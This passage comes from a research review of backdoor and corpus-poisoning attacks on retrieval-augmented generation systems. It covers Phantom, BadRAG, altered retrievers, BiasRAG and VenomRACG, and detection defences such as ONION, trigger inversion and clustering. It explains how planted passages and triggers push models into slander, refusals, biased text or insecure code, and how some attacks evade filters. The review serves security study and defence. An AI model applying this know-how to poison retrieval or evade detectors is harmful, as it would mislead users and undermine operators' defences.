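| HotpotQA | 934 | 447 | 36.5 | 60.0 |
| MS MARCO | 910 | 246 | 91.0 | 38.5 |

The replication confirms that DPR is much harder to attack. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because DPR encodes queries and passages with separate networks. They also suggest that the name may hinder the attack, because it is a strong signal for retrieving genuine documents that contain it.

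Contriever did worse here than the failure rates of 40% and 48% for "Netflix" and "Xbox" suggest. The setting was easier for the attacker, with ten results instead of five and five planted passages instead of one. Kim and colleagues also added "iPhone" to unrelated questions, as the attacker does when preparing the passages. A real question about iPhones would probably match more of the genuine passages, so the tests on natural questions are a better guide to what users would see.

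The HotpotQA results again show that retrieving more planted passages does not necessarily change more answers. Contriever returned more than twice as many planted passages as DPR, but the model refused less often with Contriever.

The way the retriever calculates scores may also partly explain the planted passage's success. The dot product increases with the lengths of the two vectors, while cosine similarity, another common measure, compares only their directions. Under the dot product, a planted passage can therefore outrank other passages just because its vector is longer. In this invented example, the query's vector has length 1.

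| Passage | Vector length | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine page about the Xbox | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Planted passage | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.20 |

The planted passage comes first under the dot product even though its vector matches the query's direction less closely. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that vector length helped the attack on Contriever. A filter based on vector length removed every Phantom passage that Contriever had retrieved, but at most 13% of those retrieved by DPR. The success rates with Contriever may therefore not hold for systems that use cosine similarity. An attacker could design the passage for cosine similarity, but it would then have to match the direction of the queries better than genuine pages about the same name.

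A less famous name might be an easier target, since fewer genuine passages would compete for the top places. But a name that was rare in the retriever's training data may have little effect on the retriever. Neither Chaudhari and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared famous names with obscure ones.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studies planted text that needs no trigger, and reports that larger, newer and proprietary embedding models were no more resistant to it. This does not show whether those models can also be made to react to a single name, because the attack it studied does not have to keep its text out of other searches.

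An average over all queries that mention a name can also hide differences between them. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) describes passages planted to match all queries about one concept. The attack still worked on the 30% of queries least like those the attacker had prepared for, but part of its overall success came from popular questions. A passage for "Netflix" might likewise come up reliably for questions about prices and less often for unusual ones.

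### Unknown retrievers and ChatRTX

The attacker apparently needs to know the retriever but not the other documents in the corpus. When Chaudhari and colleagues prepared a passage for Contriever and used it against Contriever-MSMARCO, it reached the top five only 16% of the time. It never did so against the retrievers DPR and ANCE. But a passage prepared with the MS MARCO corpus reached the top five every time when they used it on Natural Questions.

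The researchers also attacked ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about the files on a user's computer. NVIDIA did not disclose which retriever it uses, so they prepared the passages for the retriever Contriever. With the program's default collection of texts about gaming, questions containing "Xbox" retrieved the planted file first and produced answers beginning "I hate Xbox". In a collection of about 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, the trigger "credit" made the program print the emails it had retrieved. A question about finance tips without the word "credit" did not retrieve the planted file.

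This shows that the attack can work on a real product, but the researchers give only a few examples and no success rate. The result is also surprising because the passages transferred poorly between retrievers. The small collections may have helped, since the planted file had far fewer genuine passages to outrank than in MS MARCO.

### Reaching the people who ask

When the trigger is a name, the attacker wants ordinary users to activate it. Someone who wants to damage Xbox's reputation has little reason to influence people who ask about gardening, but wants to reach everyone who asks whether to buy an Xbox. Their questions contain the name, so the attacker can target them without knowing who they are.

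A common trigger word such as "author" affects people with no connection to the attacker's aim. Names fit the aim much more closely, but they can be ambiguous. "Amazon" is also a river and a rainforest, so a passage targeting the company could be retrieved for a geography question. An attacker could cover a whole subject, such as a political party, with a group of related names and terms.

Names should also remain in search queries that a language model writes, though the model may remove grammatical errors or a word like "how". It can hardly search for information about LeBron James without using his name. It might even add the name itself: if a user asks who has scored the most points in professional basketball, the model might search for "LeBron James" in the second round. Nobody seems to have tested Phantom in such a system.

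The name looks ordinary in the query, but the planted passage looks strange. One of the passages that Kim and colleagues made for "iPhone" begins "padded internationallydatric carrbha". A perplexity filter removed all the Phantom passages their retrievers had returned. Shorter strings are less conspicuous but much less effective. When Chaudhari and colleagues cut the optimised text for "Xbox" to a quarter of its length, the failure rate rose from 4% to 82%. Kim and colleagues also tried a method that writes more readable passages, and the number retrieved by Contriever fell from more than 900 per dataset to between 94 and 215.

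The language models in the original experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Under attack, four small open models gave the negative opinion for 80% to 96% of questions about Amazon, LeBron James and Xbox. They never did so without the attack. The results for refusals are less clear, because some models often refused even without an attack. Gemma-7B declined to answer 57% of the questions about Spotify without an attack and 67% with one. GPT-4 refused in only 11% to 25% of cases under attack.

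The negative answers were also crude. They began with phrases such as "I HATE Amazon", which were easy for the researchers to count but would alert almost any user. A real attacker would want something subtler, such as a false report of a safety recall. Even then, a brand's own employees are among the people most likely to ask about it, and they would be well placed to recognise a false claim.

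## Groups of related terms: political, topical and demographic triggers

A trigger that is a single name doesn't activate when people ask about the same subject in other words. Someone interested in the Republican Party may type "Trump", "red states" or "pro-life" without naming the party. *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a group of related terms as the trigger, so that any one of them should activate the attack. Its example group includes "The Republican Party" and "Donald Trump". Like Phantom, BadRAG plants passages in the corpus and doesn't modify the retriever, but the attacker needs a copy of the retriever's weights to prepare the passages.

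### How ten passages can cover a whole group

The attacker starts by listing terms related to a topic. Xue and colleagues chose terms that occurred often in news coverage of the topic or in Wikipedia articles about it. The trigger is therefore a list of words, and it may miss parts of the topic that the list leaves out.

As in Phantom, the attacker prepares a passage by comparing questions that contain a term with the same questions without it. Aiming each passage at all the terms worked poorly, because different terms move a query's vector in different directions. Using a separate passage for each term is more reliable but adds a lot of text to the corpus. As a compromise, the researchers made a passage for each term, grouped the passages whose vectors were close together, and replaced each group with one passage adjusted to suit all its terms. For example, "Trump" and "red states" might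 share a passage, while "pro-life" would need another. The table shows retrieval success rates as percentages.

| Planted passages | Each aimed at all the terms | Each aimed at a group of similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.6 | 98.2 |
| 50 | 67.8 | 99.8 |
| 100 | 69.4 | 100 |
| 200 | 71.5 | 100 |

One test used 40 terms related to Donald Trump. With ten passages, each would have to serve four terms on average.

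### The reported success rates

The abstract gives a success rate of 98.2% for ten passages, "merely 0.04% of the total corpus", but the results show that these figures belong to different corpora. The success rate comes from Natural Questions, where the corpus had 2.6 million passages, so ten passages were about 0.0004% of it. Ten passages were 0.04% of the SQuAD corpus, which had about 23,000, and the success rate there was 99.8%. The abstract therefore overstates the share of the corpus that was poisoned to reach 98.2%.

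The choice of retriever matters much more. Here are the percentages of triggered questions for which a planted passage came first.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98.2 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| ANCE | 61.6 | 16.3 | 63.9 |
| DPR | 13.9 | 22.8 | 21.6 |

Without a trigger, a planted passage came first for at most 0.21% of questions. The attack was highly reliable only with Contriever, which seems to be unusually easy to attack. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* tested nine retrievers with a single passage planted for all queries about one concept. The passage reached the top ten for over 99% of those queries with two versions of Contriever, but for 5% to 51% with the other seven retrievers.

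GPT-4 refused to answer 74.6% of the triggered Natural Questions queries, compared with 0.01% of clean ones, because the planted text made the retrieved material look private. Claude 3 refused 99.5% of the triggered queries. The retriever must have returned the planted passages almost every time for that to happen, so these tests probably used Contriever. The results would presumably be much weaker with DPR. Xue and colleagues inserted the terms at random into unrelated questions, so the refusal test doesn't show how the attack would perform on real questions about the Republican Party.

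Their test of negative answers is more realistic. They had ChatGPT write 300 questions on each topic, such as "Analyze Trump's immigration policy", and planted text based on real but one-sided news articles. ChatGPT then rated the answers. The share of GPT-4's answers about Trump that it rated negative rose from 0.22% to 72.0%, as the abstract reports. The effect varied by topic and model:

| Topic | GPT-4, clean corpus | GPT-4, poisoned corpus | Claude 3, poisoned corpus |
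|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0.2 | 72.0 | 52.5 |
| TikTok | 3.0 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| "Chinese" | 0.0 | 29.7 | 17.2 |

Passages written to be openly hostile to Trump produced negative answers only 4% of the time. Selecting true but unfavourable material worked much better.

### Altering the retriever for a topic

*Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) compares planted passages with an altered retriever on the same topics. For the first method, the researchers had ChatGPT write passages that matched the topic, then added an instruction for the language model to those passages. For the second, the attacker gives the victim a set of training pairs and a corpus containing one malicious document. Some of the pairs match questions on the topic with that document, and the victim creates the backdoor by training the retriever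 on them. The document doesn't have to look relevant, because the retriever learns to return it for the topic.

The two topics were Alzheimer's disease, for which the instruction was to add a possibly harmful link, and nutrition, for which it was to advertise a meal delivery service. Questions about Alzheimer's disease usually contain the word "Alzheimer", but no single word identifies questions about nutrition. The researchers used NFCorpus, a collection of 3,633 medical documents, and the HotpotQA corpus, which has more than 5 million documents. The table shows the percentage of on-topic questions for which a malicious document appeared.

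| Topic and corpus | Planted passages, first result | Planted passages, top 5 | Altered retriever, first result | Altered retriever, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, NFCorpus | 63 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Alzheimer's, HotpotQA | 17 | 61 | 99 | 99 |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | 14 | 25 | 97 | 97 |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 6 | 25 | 98 | 99 |

The planted passages did much worse on queries about the topic that contained no keyword, while the altered retriever did almost equally well with or without one. A retriever can apparently learn a whole subject as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to list its terms.

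Altering the retriever requires far more access than planting passages. An attacker who only plants passages needs a way to add text to the corpus and doesn't need to know the retriever. Altering the retriever works only if the victim trains on the attacker's pairs and also searches a corpus containing the attacker's document. The comparison is somewhat unfair to planting, however, because the researchers did not tune the passages to the retriever. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, ten tuned passages in a corpus of 8.8 million reached the top ten for 27% to 79% of queries about a concept, even without counting Contriever. An attacker who can read the retriever's weights could probably close part of the gap by tuning passages this way.

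The language model can also reduce the altered retriever's advantage. With Llama 3 and five documents from NFCorpus, the advertising attack succeeded on 25% of nutrition questions with planted passages and 96% with the altered retriever. But with Vicuna and ten documents, the link attack succeeded on 19% of Alzheimer's questions with planted passages and 17% with the altered retriever. The nine genuine documents probably diluted the effect of the single malicious one.

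Ordinary searches did not get worse. On NFCorpus, the first result was relevant for 48% of unrelated questions with the original retriever, 52% after honest training, and 51% and 52% with the two backdoored versions. On HotpotQA, all four retrievers scored 82%. An operator who checked only these scores would see either no change or an improvement.

### A demographic group combined with a rare token

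*Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) describes BiasRAG, an attack that makes a RAG system produce stereotyped or abusive text about a chosen group of people. Like Back-Reveal's word combinations, the trigger needs two conditions at once. The query must be about the group and contain a rare token such as "cf" or "mn".

The attacker publishes an altered query encoder and later adds biased documents to sources that its users are likely to search. The encoder's training has three aims:

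- A query about the target group that contains the token should move close to biased words.
- A query about another group that contains the token should stay close to the correct passages.
- A query about the target group without the token should stay close to the correct passages and far from the biased words.

Bagwe and colleagues define success as the increase over a clean system in the percentage of answers that contain biased words from a list.

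| Query | Text generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, with token | 90.1 | 75.1 |
| Other groups, with token | 6.9 | 12.7 |
| Target group, without token | 22.0 | 15.2 |

When the attack targeted Jewish people, stereotyped answers increased by 85% for them and by 7% to 10% for Sikhs, Muslims and Hindus. When it targeted women, elderly people or African Americans, the increase for the targeted group was 72% to 76%.

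These figures are imprecise, partly because the list of stereotype words includes "religious", "kind" and "strong", which could easily appear in a fair answer. Subtracting the clean system's rate reduces this problem but may not remove it. In a separate test of defences, success was only 59% with no defence, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The backdoor was also not very well hidden, because even without the token the system produced noticeably more biased words about the target group, and the retriever's top-five accuracy on clean queries fell from 90% to 82%.

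The two parts of the attack depend on each other. The planted documents alone gave a measured bias of 59% with the token and 49% without it. The altered encoder alone gave 61% and 54%. The token made a large difference only when the researchers combined the two, which gave 90% and 22%.

Demographic words can change search results even without an attacker. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that 28.5% of small changes to demographic details caused unfair differences in retrieval, and that details about race had the largest effect. A test of a demographic backdoor therefore needs a clean system for comparison, and Bagwe and colleagues included one.

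### Unseen wordings and neighbouring topics

Topics don't have clear boundaries. A backdoor aimed at the Republican Party might miss "GOP" if the attacker left it off the list, and it might activate on questions about Democrats or elections in general. Reducing one of these problems tends to worsen the other. Dense retrievers place texts with similar meanings close together, which helps a trigger cover new wordings but also helps it spread to related subjects.

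The result depends partly on which questions the attacker designs the passage to avoid. In this invented example, the first number in each vector measures how political a text is, the second is positive for Republican subjects and negative for Democratic ones, and the third measures how much the text is about cooking. Passage A has the vector (1.0, 0.5, −0.5) and passage B has (0.2, 1.5, −0.5).

| Question about | Vector | Score of passage A | Score of passage B |
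|---|---|---|---|
| Republican tax policy | (0.8, 0.5, 0.0) | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| How elections work | (0.8, 0.0, 0.0) | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Democratic tax policy | (0.8, −0.5, 0.0) | 0.55 | −0.59 |
| Baking bread | (0.0, 0.0, 0.9) | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Suppose a passage needs a score of 0.5 to appear in the results. Passage A then appears for all three political questions, and passage B only for the Republican one. If an attacker prepares a passage to stay out of the results only for ordinary questions, most of which have nothing to do with politics, it could easily behave like A. Tests on ordinary questions would hardly distinguish the two, because neither passage appears for the baking question.

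In the BadRAG paper, Xue and colleagues give a question about Biden's immigration policy as an example of a query that should not activate the backdoor, but they do not measure how often such questions activate it. The low activation rates they report are for general questions. They also do not test terms missing from the attacker's list.

Clop and Teglia did not test neighbouring topics either, such as other forms of dementia. A leak of this kind could have little effect on their accuracy figures. If 1% of the unrelated questions were about dementia, getting them all wrong would lower the overall score by at most one percentage point. They also do not say how much the test questions differed in wording from the training questions, so the success rates of 97% to 100% may not apply to unusual wordings.

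The best evidence on leakage between groups comes from Bagwe and colleagues. The queries about all four religions contained the token, so the gap between 85% for the target religion and at most 10% for the others must come from the group the query mentions. This suggests that training can separate closely related groups if the attacker includes the non-target groups as examples to avoid. The researchers also write that the backdoor activates on paraphrases of the target group, but their main experiments don't test this separately.

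*GASLITEing the Retrieval* provides the best retrieval evidence on unseen questions. The researchers prepared passages using half of the queries about a concept and tested them on the other half. For "iPhone", a planted passage reached the top ten for 64% of the test queries, and for 57% of the 30% of test queries least like the attacker's. For "mortgage", the figures were 72% and 59%. Coverage therefore declines gradually as questions become less familiar. However, the published sample queries for another concept, Harry Potter, all contain his name, so these results may not be much evidence about queries that use synonyms.

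In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far planted text spreads to related topics. They chose 40 main topics and generated an average of 146 related ones for each. For a question about whether there is an AI bubble, these included Microsoft stock and the dot-com bubble. In one test, they planted ten passages written for the main question and counted how often at least one reached the top five results for questions across the whole set. The rate was 9% to 14% with one retriever, 4% to 8% with DPR, and about 1% with the newer Qwen3-Embedding. Passages designed to spread reached the top five for 13% to 44% of questions. The amount of spread thus varies greatly between retrievers, and some attackers want it. But many of the related topics were fairly distant from the main one, so the low rates don't show that a passage about one party would stay out of searches about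 its rival.

Research on language models offers a better way to test synonyms. *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) uses eleven wordings for each of thirteen triggers, six for training and five for testing. Some wordings never name the subject, such as "My due date is coming up next month" for pregnancy. The same design would work for a retriever. An attacker's list could include "Trump" and "red states", and the test could use "GOP" and "the party of Lincoln", along with questions about Democrats.

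*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a trigger in a language model can work better after rewording. The phrase "it quacks like a duck" produced harmful behaviour in 23.8% of answers, compared with 17.5% for the duck-related trigger used in training and less than 0.2% with no trigger. Language models and retrievers learn different tasks, so this result is only a reason to test unseen wordings in retrievers.

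### Whether a topic trigger is a backdoor

Researchers disagree about what to call these attacks. Xue and colleagues describe BadRAG as a retrieval backdoor, although the attack doesn't change the retriever. Clop and Teglia use "backdoor" only for the altered retriever and call the planted passages "corpus poisoning". *GASLITEing the Retrieval* treats passages aimed at a concept as search-engine optimisation, which means adjusting text so that it ranks higher. Chaudhari and colleagues have published Phantom both as "General Trigger Attacks" and as "General Backdoor Attacks".

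The argument for using the term "backdoor" is based on how the system behaves. The operator doesn't know which condition the attacker chose, and tests on general questions are unlikely to reveal it. It matters little to the operator whether the cause is in the retriever or the corpus.

The argument against calling these attacks backdoors is that a search system is supposed to return different material for different topics. If a retriever returns a misleading article about Alzheimer's disease when people ask about the disease, it is working correctly and the problem is the article. If this counted as a backdoor, so would every slanted web page, with its subject as the trigger. Gong and colleagues reserve the term for attacks with explicit triggers and describe their own as "trigger-free", even though it targets questions around a chosen topic. "Misinformation" is not always the right word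 either, since BadRAG's most effective passages about Trump used real news articles.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* suggests another test for a classical backdoor, which is that rewording the trigger should disable it. This test is hard to defend because AgentPoison's trigger phrases usually still worked after rewording, and few people would deny that AgentPoison is a backdoor.

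A more useful test is whether the attacker's document ranks highly because it is relevant. Clop and Teglia's altered retriever is a backdoor by this test, because it would return the attacker's document for nutrition questions whatever the document was about. The retriever in *Backdoor in the Loop* is an even clearer case, since it returned a passage about Pavia Cathedral for any question with "author". The nutrition passages that ChatGPT wrote are targeted manipulation, because they compete with genuine passages on relevance. BadRAG falls in between, because its passages are partly about the topic but also contain meaningless text that raises their scores above what their relevance alone would produce.

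The distinction affects how an operator repairs the system. Replacing an altered retriever with a clean one removes the learned link between the topic and the document. If the attacker only planted relevant passages, a new retriever may well return them too, so the operator has to find and delete them.

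## How well each kind of trigger escapes detection

Researchers often describe natural triggers as stealthier than rare tokens, usually considering only the query. A natural trigger does not necessarily help an attacker evade defences that inspect the passages or the retriever instead.

### What the main defences inspect

ONION, a widely used defence from 2021, inspects a model's input text. It measures the text's perplexity, then measures it again with each word left out in turn. If the text becomes much more predictable without a word, ONION removes that word. Here is how this might work for the query "who wrote Dracula cf", with invented numbers.

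| Word deleted | Perplexity of the remaining text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 240 | |
| who | 290 | +50 |
| wrote | 310 | +70 |
| Dracula | 170 | −70 |
| cf | 60 | −180 |

ONION, which removes words that raise a query's perplexity by more than a set limit, is likely to catch rare tokens but miss common words and fluent sentences. In a query containing both "cf" and "Dracula", ONION deletes only "cf" if the limit is 100. If the limit is 50, it also deletes "Dracula", and the search fails. This is a particular problem for search because the least predictable word in a query is often the most important.

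Corpus filters flag passages to which a language model assigns low probability. They should catch text that an attacker has optimised without regard for readability, however ordinary the trigger is. The perplexity filter that Kim and colleagues tried on Phantom caught such text. Filters of this kind should miss false statements written in good English.

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, inspects the model. Software searches for an input that makes the model behave as if it had a backdoor. Xu and colleagues adapted this idea to dense retrievers. Their software looks for an artificial word vector, u, that strongly affects the suspect retriever but not a clean one. In simplified form, it maximises the average over ordinary questions x of

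D_suspect(x, u) − 0.5 × D_clean(x, u)

where D is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the question's vectors with and without u. Suppose that adding "author" to questions gives an average D of 0.8 in the suspect retriever and 0.1 in the clean one. The score is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. The word "not" might give 0.3 in both, for a score of only 0.15. The software then flags questions that contain a word whose vector is close to u.

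This method should suit a single fixed word, whether common or rare. It is less suited to a topic or a grammatical error, which no single word represents. It also needs a clean retriever for comparison.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, describes similar limits. Reconstruction performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's test rounds. But it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it can perform poorly when several triggers have the same effect, as with BadRAG's groups of political terms, or when the trigger resembles harmless data, as the word "how" does.

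*CSO-LLM* (2026) compares how well different methods reconstruct two triggers in language models, the rare token "mb" and the phrase "Tell me seriously". Some older methods recovered "mb" well, but only in some settings. They fell furthest behind the study's own method on the phrase, which is both longer and more natural than "mb", so either property could explain the gap. The researchers did not test PICCOLO, an older detector, on "mb" because its list of candidate tokens did not include that string. A nonsense token can therefore escape detection because it is not on the list, which is much less likely to happen with an everyday word.

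The last group of defences looks for unusual clusters in the vectors. Activation clustering divides the vectors into groups and treats one group, often the smaller, as suspect. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the vectors vary most and flags those that lie furthest along it. Both should work best when an attack gathers its texts in one region, as AgentPoison does by design. Triggers that are names or topics are harder to detect with these methods, because harmless texts about the same subject also lie close together.

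### Ordinary words in the query, odd tokens in the code

Attacks on code search combine a natural trigger with an unnatural passage. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that retrieve existing code and give it to a language model as examples. The attacker wants the model to write programs with security flaws.

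The attacker publishes an altered retriever and gets vulnerable code into the corpus, for example by posting it on a public site. When a query contains a common word such as "file", the retriever ranks code containing an odd token such as "obos" higher. Li and colleagues call the odd token the trigger. Under the definition used for the other attacks, the trigger is "file", because that word activates the backdoor and "obos" only marks the code to be returned.

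The tests used the query words "given", "file" and "get", which appear in 7.8%, 6.3% and 8.0% of the test queries. The corpus had about 22,000 pieces of Python code, including ten that the attacker had planted.

Two earlier attacks, DeadCode and BadCode, have the same two-sided design. DeadCode marks the planted code with lines that never run, and BadCode marks it by renaming functions or variables. VenomRACG, by Li and colleagues, uses tokens that are rare in ordinary code but common in code with known vulnerabilities, so they match the vocabulary of the planted code. VenomRACG also trains the retriever differently, so token choice does not account for all the differences between the attacks.

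The table shows results for an attacker who could not see the corpus. All figures are percentages of queries that contain the word.

| Query word | Attack | Planted code in top five | Vulnerable output, GPT-4o | Vulnerable output, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | DeadCode | 3.7 | 21.5 | 24.3 |
| given | BadCode | 0.2 | 20.7 | 22.6 |
| given | VenomRACG | 51.3 | 41.4 | 38.7 |
| file | DeadCode | 1.2 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
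| file | BadCode | 1.2 | 21.8 | 20.8 |
| file | VenomRACG | 39.4 | 29.5 | 24.4 |
| get | DeadCode | 0.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 |
| get | BadCode | 0.4 | 24.5 | 20.2 |
| get | VenomRACG | 42.1 | 29.5 | 32.9 |

VenomRACG was far better at getting its code into the search results. When the attacker could see the corpus, its code reached the top five at similar rates, 37% to 50%. The study's introduction gives 51% for that setting, but its findings report that figure for the setting where the attacker could not see the corpus.

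The effect on the finished programs was smaller and is harder to measure. Without an attack, 18% of GPT-4o's programs and 8% of DeepSeek's counted as vulnerable. With BadCode, DeepSeek's rate rose to between 18% and 23%, although BadCode's planted code reached the top ten for at most 4% of queries. Planted code cannot explain most of that rise, so BadCode is probably a better baseline than the system without an attack. Compared with BadCode, VenomRACG raised the share of vulnerable programs by 4 to 21 percentage points, depending on the word, the model and the setting.

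A language model classified the programs as vulnerable or safe. When Li and colleagues compared its labels with those of human reviewers on 100 programs, it had correctly flagged 71% of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 23% of the safe ones. At that error rate, it would flag about 23% of programs even if all of them were safe, so most of the apparent effect of the earlier attacks could come from false positives.

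On queries without the chosen word, VenomRACG's retrievers ranked the correct code slightly higher than the clean retriever did. As with "how" in agentic search, this score leaves out the queries that the backdoor affects.

### How many planted snippets the detectors caught

Li and colleagues tested three detectors on the planted code: activation clustering, spectral signatures and KillBadCode. KillBadCode uses a simple statistical model of code to find improbable tokens, then removes every snippet that contains one. They report that all three attacks (DeadCode, BadCode and VenomRACG) were practically undetectable with only ten planted snippets. For the main comparison, they planted more snippets for DeadCode and BadCode until those snippets reached the top ten results about as often as VenomRACG's. The table shows the percentage of planted snippets that each detector caught.

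| Query word | Attack | KillBadCode | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | DeadCode | 69 | 91 | 2 |
| given | BadCode | 69 | 82 | 4 |
| given | VenomRACG | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| file | DeadCode | 100 | 95 | 7 |
| file | BadCode | 100 | 78 | 4 |
| file | VenomRACG | 70 | 55 | 0 |
| get | DeadCode | 100 | 61 | 15 |
| get | BadCode | 100 | 72 | 6 |
| get | VenomRACG | 55 | 75 | 0 |

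For "file" and "get", KillBadCode flagged the tokens of both earlier attacks as unusual and removed every planted snippet. It flagged none of VenomRACG's tokens, but still removed 55% to 70% of its snippets because they happened to contain harmless tokens that it flagged as improbable. When Li and colleagues ran it on a clean corpus, it flagged exactly the same harmless tokens. Matching VenomRACG's tokens to the vocabulary of vulnerable code therefore hid them from this filter.

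Removing planted code by accident still weakens the attack. In the tests with "file" and a visible corpus, planting five snippets instead of ten lowered the top-five rate from 50% to 31%. But a filter that makes this many mistakes may also delete a lot of genuine code, making it useless in practice. Li and colleagues report only the share of planted snippets caught, and a detector that deleted the whole corpus would score 100% on that measure. The clustering results also lack a false-positive rate. If activation clustering labels nearly half of a clean corpus as suspect, catching 55% of the planted snippets is hardly better than chance.

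The study's figures do not support its description of VenomRACG as having "extremely low detectability" under both vector-based detectors. Activation clustering caught more than half of VenomRACG's snippets in every case, and for "get" it caught a larger share than for either earlier attack. Spectral signatures caught none of them, but also caught few of the earlier attacks' snippets.

The VenomRACG percentages probably also come from very few snippets. They are all multiples of 5%, which would fit a total of 20, ten from each setting. In that case, 65% means 13 snippets, and a detector that catches 10% of snippets on average would miss all 20 about one time in eight.

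A programmer might spot VenomRACG's tokens more reliably than these detectors. Some are ordinary words, such as "founder" and "attic", but "smugg" and "obos" are odd names for variables. The researchers did not test whether people would notice them. Filtering the queries would not help, because programmers often type "file" and "get".

### Rare tokens and natural phrases in language models

Three studies of backdoors in language models compare triggers or defences more directly. They provide only indirect evidence about retrieval because none of the attacked models ranks passages.

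In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned the preference data that developers use to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoored model was meant to comply with violent requests when they came with a trigger. One version used the rare token "SUDO" and another used a varied set of angry sentences. In a test on 50 samples, adding "SUDO" raised perplexity by 59%, compared with 2.7% for an angry sentence. A perplexity filter should therefore detect "SUDO" much more easily.

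Dutta and colleagues then tried six defences, but only against the angry sentences. Without a defence, a small Llama model gave harmful answers to 75.8% of violent requests that came with angry sentences it had not seen in training. Filtering the training data with ONION lowered this to 70.5%, spectral signatures to 72.5% and activation clustering to 75.2%. WAG, which averages the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model, was the most effective and lowered the rate to 53.2%.

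These defences did little against natural sentences, but the study does not show that they would have done better against "SUDO". The backdoor also does not account for all the harmful answers. The same model with the "SUDO" backdoor answered 41.5% of the angry requests harmfully, although its training had not made anger a trigger. If that is roughly the normal rate for a model trained on such data, the angry backdoor added 34 points and WAG removed about two-thirds of them. Dutta and colleagues call WAG "only marginally effective", which seems too harsh.

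They also asked GPT-5.2 to find 50 poisoned examples among 500. It did better when the instructions gave more detail about the attack. In the most detailed version, it was asked to look for anger unrelated to the request. Software had paired the sentences and requests at random, so each part was natural but the combination often was not. TrojanRAG has the same weakness when "Can you tell me:" appears before a news item.

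A natural trigger does not always get past ONION. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how a backdoor spreads when one language model learns from another. Their triggers were uncommon but ordinary words, such as "orchid" and "atlas", placed in sentences where they made sense. ONION cut the attack success rate from 89% to 31%, more than three of the four other defences did, probably because perplexity depends partly on how rare a word is, even in a fluent sentence. ONION might therefore detect an unusual surname as easily as "orchid", but it would probably detect "Netflix" or "how" less easily.

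### Words against subjects as triggers

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, by Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), tests two kinds of trigger against the same defences. The attacker wants a model to give negative answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. In the token-based attacks, the prompt must also contain particular words, such as "exactly" or "btw". In the meaning-based attacks, the subject alone is the trigger. The paper does not test nonsense strings, so its results are more useful for comparing word triggers with subject triggers than for comparing rare triggers with natural ones.

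Another language model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 (none) to 1. The clean model averaged 0.13. The table gives averages across the three subjects and several amounts of poisoned data, for the simpler of two ways of preparing the training examples. CBA is the combination of words that Huang and colleagues proposed.

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
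| CBA | words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| EmbedX | words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VPI | subject | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| SFT | subject | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| DPO | subject | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

CROW trains the suspect model further so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from one layer to the next. It did not weaken VPI, but it removed most or all of the effect of the other two subject triggers. EmbedX, a token-based attack, kept about two-thirds of its effect. The kind of trigger therefore does not predict which backdoors survive. VPI may be stronger because its training examples came from GPT-4, whereas the other attacks used answers from the weaker model under attack.

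CROW was also costly. The treated models scored 0.29 to 0.40 on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.46 for the clean model.

CleanGen compares the suspect model's word probabilities with those of a clean model. Where the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen substitutes the clean model's word. It brought all five attacks close to the clean score with almost no loss of general knowledge, but it needs a second model that the operator can trust.

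These experiments measure whether a defence stops the harmful behaviour, not whether it detects the backdoor. The CleanGen result is still a reason to compare a downloaded retriever with the public original it was made from, although a sample of ordinary queries would almost certainly not contain the trigger "cf".

### Whether natural triggers are stealthier

Natural triggers mostly escape detection in the query, because filters are unlikely to flag a common word, a famous name or a popular topic. Unnatural triggers can also pass. AgentPoison's phrases barely changed the perplexity of whole requests, although hardly anyone would type them. Grammatical errors are natural triggers, but they are easy to remove by paraphrasing the question.

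The claim often fails in the corpus. How strange a planted passage looks seems to depend more on the attacker's access than on the trigger. Phantom's attacker cannot change the retriever and has to plant gibberish, while TrojanRAG's attacker trains the retriever and can use fluent passages even with "cf" as the trigger. The attacker in *Backdoor in the Loop* plants nothing. Code search is a partial exception, because DeadCode and BadCode altered the retriever and still left tokens that a filter could find.

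An everyday trigger may be easier to find than a rare one by testing the retriever itself. An operator could add each of several thousand common words and famous names to a set of questions and compare the results with those of a clean retriever. Short strings such as "cf" may be in the retriever's list of tokens, and an operator could test those too, but there are far too many longer nonsense strings to try. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of trigger in this way.

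In the table below, "LM" means the evidence comes from language models or text classifiers. "Untested" means there seems to be no published test.

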